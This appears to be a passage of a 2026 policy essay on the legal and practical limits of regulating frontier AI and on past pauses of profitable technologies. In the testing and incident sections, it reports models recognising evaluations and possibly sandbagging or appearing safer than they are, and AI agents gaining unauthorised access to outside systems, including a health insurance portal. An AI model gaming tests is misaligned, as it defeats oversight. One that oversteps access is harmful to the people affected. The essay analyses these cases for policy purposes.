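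The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown* (1952). During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action, less when Congress has been silent, and least when the president acts against its will. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a law on economic emergencies did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

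### The federal reviews of 2026

A president may ask companies to take part in reviews without a new statute, as in Executive Order 14409. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw its two best models was compulsory, so it needed legal authority. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department cited an export regulation and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on technologies essential to national security. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the department had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

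*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) called this authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog disputes an important step, arguing that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that giving someone access to a model is an export. A foreign customer who types a question receives the model's answer but not its weights. If a court agreed, the order would lose the congressional authorization that makes a president's position strongest under *Youngstown*.

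Even on the government's reading, export law is a poor basis for a general licence or a pause, because it controls what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals and gives no obvious power to stop Americans from training a model at home. The June order shut out American customers only as a side effect, though it could have slowed research directly by excluding Anthropic's foreign employees.

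A company could challenge an informal request by arguing that officials had threatened it into silence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses in order to suppress someone's speech. But the company would have to be willing to sue a government that can hurt it in other ways. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball asking who outside the AI companies could bring a free speech case. Users who lost access to a model might try, arguing that they have a right to receive its answers.

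### State laws after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as also limiting state regulation of that commerce when Congress has not acted. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, and a court may strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

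In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, so the law changed how farmers elsewhere kept their animals. The Supreme Court upheld it and rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it affects business in other states.

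*Ross* makes it hard to argue, as the White House suggested in March 2026, that California cannot regulate AI merely because developers work across state borders. SB 53 treats companies from California and Texas alike. A rule requiring models to pass a test before they are sold in California would also resemble the pork law. But *Ross* offers much less support for California ordering a company to stop training in Texas a model that it never offered to Californians, because the state would then be directly regulating conduct elsewhere.

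### Whether a pause would take property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a rule can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe demanded compensation for a 32-month halt on building while a regional agency worked on a plan to protect the lake. The Supreme Court held that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking. It told judges to weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and added that a halt of more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

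A six-month pause on training would probably pass this test. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and those whose leaders asked for a slower pace in September 2026 would struggle to argue that they had not expected one. A long pause is riskier because chips lose value faster than land does. If a chip is useful for five years, a one-year halt would cover 20 percent of its life and a 32-month halt would cover 53 percent. But the owner could use the chips for other work, and the Supreme Court has said that owners of movable property should expect regulation to reduce or sometimes eliminate its value.

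A company that won a takings claim would normally receive compensation, but the pause would stay in force. Congress might still hesitate to pass a long pause if the government could owe billions of dollars.

Disclosure requirements can also raise property claims. xAI argued that AB 2013, California's AI training data law, takes its trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Legislators can reduce the risk of such claims by requiring only general summaries or by keeping the details confidential.

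### National security and judicial deference

Courts are more willing to accept strong measures when the government says a foreign adversary threatens the country. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but gave substantial weight to the government's judgment that China could use the app to collect Americans' data. In 2023, a federal judge blocked Montana's own ban on TikTok, partly because foreign affairs are a federal responsibility.

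If rivalry with China subsided, the government would find it harder to defend an AI rule on these grounds. Judges would want more evidence of danger at home. The export law behind the June order also requires a link to national security, which a company could more easily dispute if the two countries were on good terms. Less rivalry could therefore make Congress more willing to restrain AI companies while weakening one legal defence of those limits.

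The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much can depend on a security claim. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth relied on two statutes.

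In August a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had offered only a four-page memorandum as justification and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The judge accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticism. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the parallel designation. They accepted that the military could not be sure Claude would work as needed, and found that the military had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

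The D.C. Circuit, reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict, had already declined to suspend the designation in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree. These rulings are only a loose guide to licensing, since a government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to regulate everyone. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Thomas Lee of Fordham University argues that such disputes should stay out of constitutional law altogether and that Congress and the people should limit the military's use of AI.

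Courts have ruled against the government even when it invoked national security, as in the steel seizure case during the Korean War and the Pentagon Papers case during the Vietnam War. Congress can also regulate commerce without a foreign threat, and a court could uphold a licensing requirement because it protects Americans from an engineered disease. If rivalry between states subsided, the loss of judicial deference to security claims would therefore matter most to presidents acting under old security statutes, and much less to a new law based on evidence of danger at home.

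Less rivalry between states could help a pacing rule or a pause survive a court challenge. While China is racing, a company can argue that slowing American developers harms the security the government claims to protect. That argument weakens as the threat recedes. A treaty with China would help further, because the Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty. The treaty could not override the First Amendment, but it would give the government strong evidence that the limit served an important purpose.

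The ratings below are rough estimates and assume careful drafting. State laws also face the risk that Congress will override them.

| Rule | Main legal objection | Risk for a new federal statute | Risk for a president or agency without a clear statute | Risk for a state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Compelled speech | Low for facts, moderate for judgments about risk | Moderate to high | Low for facts, moderate for judgments about risk |
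| Licence to train above a compute threshold | Restricts the making of speech | Low to moderate | High | Moderate, or high if it covers training in other states |
| Licence to release a model | Prior restraint | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Pacing rule based on compute | Agency exceeds its powers | Low to moderate | High | High if it covers training in other states |
| Pause on training for up to a year | Taking of property | Low to moderate | High | High if it covers training in other states |
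| Pause on training for several years | Taking of property | Moderate, mainly the cost of compensation | High | High |
| Ban on publishing weights | Prior restraint | Moderate | High | Moderate to high |
| Ban on publishing AI research | Prior restraint | High | Very high | Very high |

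## Whether governments can test and police frontier developers

Even a rule that survives in court restrains companies only if someone finds out when they break it. If inspectors rarely catch violators, even a ruinous fine may deter nobody, as the earlier example of an expected fine showed. A regulator of frontier AI has to decide which models its rules cover, test those models, learn of accidents and violations quickly, and stop a dangerous release in time. American, British and European officials can do parts of this job.

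### Budgets, staff and powers

Several bills in Congress would give more work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a budget of just under $1 billion. America has about 95 power reactors, so the NRC spends roughly as much per reactor as CAISI has for the whole AI industry. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because the NRC also oversees nuclear waste and hospitals' radioactive material.

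| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Access | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Very few | By agreement with developers | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Over 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Over 125, many on other work | May demand documents and access to models | The Commission may restrict or recall a model |
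| NRC | A little under $1 billion | About 2,800 | Inspectors stationed at every plant | No reactor may run without a licence |

The British and European figures date from 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute has the strongest technical reputation of the three AI bodies, but it has no legal power over developers and is not asking for any. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

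CAISI has problems besides money. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who report to the president's staff may find it hard to publish findings that contradict his opinion of a company.

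The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is far larger. Its classified hacking test determines which models the June executive order covers. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that a developer may refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the NSA's assessment, and may never learn the result. Because the test is secret, a company cannot train a model to do well or badly on its questions, but outsiders cannot catch the agency's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

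### Which models a law covers

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the models below the threshold fall outside its definition.

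Anthropic is still subject to part of the law. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer and, if its revenue is large enough, must publish a safety plan. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have exceeded the threshold. But the duties to publish a risk assessment at release and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so a company could release a model close to the frontier without either duty applying to it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its rules should still cover many of these models.

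The threshold is outdated mainly because training methods have improved. Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 improved models about as much as tripling the computing power would have. If that is right, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train would now take 10²⁶ and fall outside California's SB 53, though it would be no less dangerous. Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would bring in more small developers and harmless models. From 2027 a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the changes would take effect only if the legislature passed them.

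Other measures have different weaknesses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan wants companies to share such measures, but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable at that stage. Regulators could instead decide which models to cover by their abilities, as the NSA does, but would have to test a model to learn whether the law covers it. It would be simpler to cover every model from any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. Very few companies are at the frontier, and their spending is easier to check than their models' abilities.

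### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognises a test can mislead the people running it. It may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is (O'Brien, *Evaluation Awareness*). When the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

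This greatly weakens the evidence from a clean result, though it does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppose testers run 200 scenarios and see no misconduct. If the true rate of misconduct is *p*, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1.5 percent, provided the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. If suspicion might change its behaviour, they can rely only on the eight scenarios in which it showed no suspicion, and the same calculation allows a rate of up to 31 percent.

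Results from even those eight scenarios may be misleading, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings, so they can also look for unstated suspicion. No American or British law gives government testers a right to such access, but the European Commission can demand even a model's source code.

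Outsiders who check a company's own risk assessment face a similar difficulty. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models. The review was also light, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

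In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the risk from automated research in the July models as low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Laws like SB 53 mostly hold companies to plans they wrote themselves, so a state that cannot check judgments about a model's risk or whether it has crossed a threshold will have trouble enforcing those plans.

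Testing can itself cause harm. During one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, AI agents with internet access took action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The institute resumed most of its work around 1 October. A well-funded government tester was therefore unable to run some of its most important tests for several weeks.

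### Learning about accidents in time

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since it mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, which might not have told Australia's government.

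A strict reporting deadline does not help while the company is unaware of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January. Anthropic did not discover this until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 test records had found three such incidents but missed this one. Anthropic came across the missing records while preparing material for METR, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything.

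Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out. It found no further incidents as serious. Reading those 9.2 million records at one a minute would take one official about 77 years of full-time work. Regulators will therefore have to rely on AI for such searches. Here, Anthropic used a Claude model to look for misconduct by other Claude models.

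Legislators must also decide which incidents developers have to report. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) mentions a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan adds that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what other people do with it, so a reporting duty would miss most accidents involving such models.

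### Reviews that end before the test does

OpenAI proposed in June requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that such a review constrains companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and therefore least when CAISI is busiest.

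Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release four models a month, a full test takes ten experts a month, and CAISI has twenty experts. CAISI can then test two of the four models. If a test detects the fault in half of the dangerously faulty models it is used on, CAISI will catch one faulty model in four. If developers release eight models a month, it will catch only one in eight, even though the law and the number of experts haven't changed.

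Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would also give companies a reason to want more testers at CAISI, because a staff shortage could delay their releases. They lose nothing from a shortage if they may release a model as soon as time runs out. In 1992 American drug companies accepted fees that paid for more reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, because they could not sell a drug until the agency had approved it.

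The voluntary federal review has a similar weakness. Breaking Defense reports that David Sacks welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. But if a review never delays a release, developers will have little time to fix a fault that testers find in the last week.

Governments can act quickly once they decide to, as the Commerce Department did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. It is harder for them to decide in time which model to stop. With open-weight models, they have to decide before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

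### Evaluators, auditors and records of computing power

One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several organisations to verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive almost the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them computers and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

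METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable, since publishing such details might intensify the race, but readers have to take METR's word for much of its argument. METR also has no legal right to continue if Anthropic withdraws its access.

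Government inspectors could read such secrets in confidence, and a company could not send them away. The NRC's resident inspectors work this way, and the agency periodically moves them to other plants to keep them from growing too close to the staff. The SAFE AI Act would likewise put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Licensed auditors could examine more companies without a large government staff. The companies that joined the September accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but Khan doubts that enough people are qualified to audit frontier AI. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Khan says the usual remedies are to rotate auditors or have someone else select them. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks the government might be able to do the work more quickly itself.

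The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer pick their own. The federation also suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the NSA's reviews. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they would take no money from the developers they assess. The federation concedes that this extra step would take time and money, and the centres would still depend on the agencies that fund them.

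Government testers may also depend on the industry for their tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that Scale AI had made a test to help federal agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Meta bought almost half of Scale in 2025. The test may be excellent, but an agency should have it independently checked before using it to judge Meta's models or its competitors'.

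Hardware monitoring would let a regulator enforce some limits without evaluating models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose requiring each company to log every job run on its chips and disclose how much of its computing power goes to research on more capable models. In their example, a pacing rule lowers that share from 66 percent to 20 percent.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company limited to 20 percent could secretly use 26 percent. Under the 5 percent limit that Lifland and colleagues propose, it could use 11 percent, more than twice its allowance. Even an accurate log would miss gains from better training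 methods, which let a company progress faster with the same share of its chips.

### What money could fix

Much of this weakness is a political choice. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. Britain, whose economy is about an eighth the size of America's, gives its institute eight or nine times as much as Congress gave CAISI. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls on the US government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

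Rivalry with China does not explain the shortage of testers well. A government that fears China has good reason to pay for them, since CAISI also assesses Chinese models. Fear of AI hacking has already led the US government to give the NSA a larger role.

But money would not solve everything quickly. Khan expects CAISI's main difficulty to be hiring people with experience at frontier developers, which can pay them far more. Some would later return to the companies they had tested, so the agency would need conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods. There is also no agreed method yet for measuring loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. Over several years, capacity depends mostly on political will, but over the next few months a lack of capacity limits what governments can do.

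That limit affects licences that depend on safety tests more than caps on the size of training runs or pauses on the largest ones, which mainly need inspectors who can count chips and question staff. The law can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear law does by letting the NRC refuse a licence without proving that a reactor is dangerous. If Congress applied the same principle to the most capable AI models today, the result might be close to a pause, because developers could not yet prove that their models are safe.

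## When governments have halted or slowed profitable technologies

A law requiring AI developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it would make a very profitable industry wait. Governments have made other industries wait, in one case within three months of a scandal and in another after seventy years. Most of these industries had little to do with rivalry between states, so their history shows what governments do about a profitable hazard when they don't fear a foreign competitor.

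### How common restraint is

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI researcher Katja Grace disputes the idea that holding back a valuable technology would be radical. She lists about ten fields in which she guesses that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed research or use. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have also declined to clone people or alter their genes, without any explicit agreement.

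AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has examined three cases more closely: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, marks the other candidates as uninvestigated. In the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concludes that social norms can block a technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have good reason to refuse approval because they take the blame if something they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it proves useful. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone could have collected the money. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year, for example, but no company could charge for it.

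Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, think such examples prove little. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, so they benefit if readers believe automation is inevitable. They argue that a society can easily give up a technology if a substitute works about as well. Americans could do without new reactors because they had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and his co-authors accept human cloning as a real exception, but note that it would take decades to give a country any advantage.

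Jeffrey Heninger, who did the AI Impacts case studies, argues in an earlier essay, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, that regulation can stifle one industry while the rest of society carries on. He adds that a cluster of innovation crushed by regulation usually does not just move to another country. His evidence comes mostly from pauses of about fifty years, far longer than anyone in Congress is proposing for AI.

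### Drug licensing after thalidomide

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry, mainly because he thought its prices were too high and its advertising was misleading. The industry fought his bill, and by June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of what the companies disliked.

In July newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the manufacturer had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 babies were born with deformities in the United States. Kefauver added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October. The scandal took less than three months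 to overcome the commercial opposition that had weakened the bill for three years. But Congress did not restore Kefauver's limits on drug patents, which were unrelated to birth defects.

Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. After 1962, it had to wait for approval. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal resembles the 1938 rule because it would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* notes that the 1938 rule had also followed a disaster.

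The vote came two weeks before the Cuban Missile Crisis, so intense rivalry with the Soviet Union did not stop Congress from regulating an industry that had little to do with that rivalry. The law also slowed the introduction of new drugs. Their number fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s, though part of the decline came before the law. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the slowdown had harmed patients more than the law had helped them. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which suggests that the ordinary pace can do great harm in an emergency. Congress has nevertheless kept the requirement for more than sixty years.

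### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic airliner is the clearest case of a government dropping a technology while foreign rivals went ahead. Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144, and both projects were ahead of the American one. Invention and Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* describes supporters' claims that winning the race would bring as many as 50,000 jobs and that losing it would send a fortune abroad. Airlines had ordered 122 of the American aircraft, according to HistoryLink. President Nixon appealed to national greatness and technological leadership in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, and promised not to start production until the government had settled all environmental concerns.

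Boeing needed public money to build prototypes of its supersonic transport (SST), and opponents in Congress attacked the cost, the noise and the possible damage to the ozone layer. The Senate refused the money in December 1970, but a compromise kept the project alive until the following March. Time's *How the SST Died* recounts that Nixon telephoned a wavering Republican before the decisive vote. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funds (Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*), which came to only $134 million, according to League of Conservation Voters' *SST*. An attempt to revive the project failed in May by 58 votes to 37 (The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971)). HistoryLink puts the layoffs at 7,500.

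The countries that won the race to build supersonic airliners gained little from it. Britain and France built 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union built 17 Tu-144s, all heavily subsidised, according to Invention and Technology's *The Other Ssts*. From 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over its land, which kept Concorde off many of the most valuable routes.

Ending the supersonic airliner was a weaker kind of restraint than a pause on AI would be, because Congress only had to stop paying for it, whereas AI companies raise their own money. The airliner also mattered for prestige and trade rather than defence, and in the same years Congress was paying for a supersonic bomber, the B-1.

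A simple game in Grace's essay helps to explain when a rival's progress should matter. Two sides each decide whether to spend 1 on building a technology. If only one builds and there is no disaster, it takes 10 from the other. If either builds, there is a chance *p* of a disaster in which both sides lose 10. A side that builds alone can expect −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than not building if *p* is above 45 percent. If the other side is building anyway, a side loses 10 by holding back and can expect to lose 1 + 10*p* by joining in, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. When *p* is between 45 and 90 percent, each side does best to copy the other.

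Grace made up the payoffs, and few officials put the danger from AI near 45 percent. But a small prize can deter building just as a large danger can. If the winner could take only 0.5, building would not be worthwhile even with no risk. The prize in the supersonic race turned out to be small, whereas American leaders think the prize in AI is enormous.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear reactors

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating a dangerous microbe by accident. A meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the halt with safety rules, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of federal research grants. The next month the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard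 and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments anyway. After a panel of ordinary residents studied the matter, the council let the work resume in February 1977 under a local safety law.

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence for flexible rules that involve the industry, but the industry barely existed at the time. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, was founded in 1976, and its human insulin reached patients in 1982. The scientists gave up months of research rather than billions of dollars. Bills to bind private companies failed in Congress, and the government soon loosened its rules as experience showed that the work was safer than many had feared.

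The biologists also did not know that a rival, the Soviet Union, was still secretly developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. The Soviet program later used genetic engineering.

The nuclear industry had far more to lose. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980 and granted a full-power licence that August, so the formal pause lasted about 11 or 17 months, depending on which date is taken as its end.

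Rising costs did much more damage than the pause. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because the rules kept changing during construction. No company that started building a reactor between 1978 and 2013 finished it. The last successful start came before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have caused the decline by itself. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

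AI Impacts estimates that if cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Compared with natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero. A rule that successfully restrains an industry can therefore leave the public worse off if the substitute is more dangerous.

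France had little oil and responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building nuclear reactors, which came to supply 70 percent of its electricity. That fits Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes. Germany fits it less well. In 2010 it extended the life of its reactors, which would have given energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, according to *Efficacy of AI activism*. It reversed that decision the next year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although it burned more coal as a result.

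*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, who helps run Mechanize, divides moratoriums into those that governments soon lift, such as the one on recombinant DNA, and those that become bans, such as the one on human cloning. American reactors belong partly to both groups, since the NRC soon lifted its formal pause but rising costs deterred new projects for decades. Germany's 2011 reactor halt was meant to last three months and became permanent. AI companies therefore have some reason to distrust a promise that a pause will be short, and a sponsor who intends a short pause could write an expiry date into the law.

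### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In 1923 General Motors began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died after breathing tetraethyl lead, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and the producer, Ethyl, suspended sales in May 1925.

The Surgeon General called a conference that month. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, told the conference that better motor fuel was essential to civilisation and called the additive an apparent gift of God. In January 1926 a committee of experts found no good reason for a ban but recommended further study. Sales resumed, and for about forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the additive's dangers.

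The United States removed lead from petrol largely because another powerful industry came to want it gone. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers planned to fit to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. In 1976, a court upheld the agency's limits on lead in other petrol by a single vote. The final ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, seventy years after the committee's report.

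Restrictions on asbestos were similarly delayed, but for different reasons. Inhaled asbestos fibres cause cancers that usually appear decades later. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a ban, and in 1989 it issued one that would have covered almost every asbestos product by 1997. In October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The statute required the agency to use the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately, and the judges held that the EPA had not properly considered milder ones. They also objected that some parts of the ban would cost $30 million to $40 million for each life saved.

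Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. By then, lawsuits had already caused most of the decline in asbestos use. American consumption had fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a tenth of that by 1991, and the largest manufacturer had filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from sick workers. Liability restrains a company only if victims can show what harmed them and the company expects to still exist when it has to pay. It might therefore restrain companies whose AI agents could break into computers, but it might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

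Both delays occurred because manufacturers defended a profitable product and officials lacked evidence or the power to demand it. In the asbestos case, a court also read the statute strictly. Neither delay resulted from competition with a foreign rival, so these obstacles would remain for AI if relations with China became friendly.

### The six cases compared

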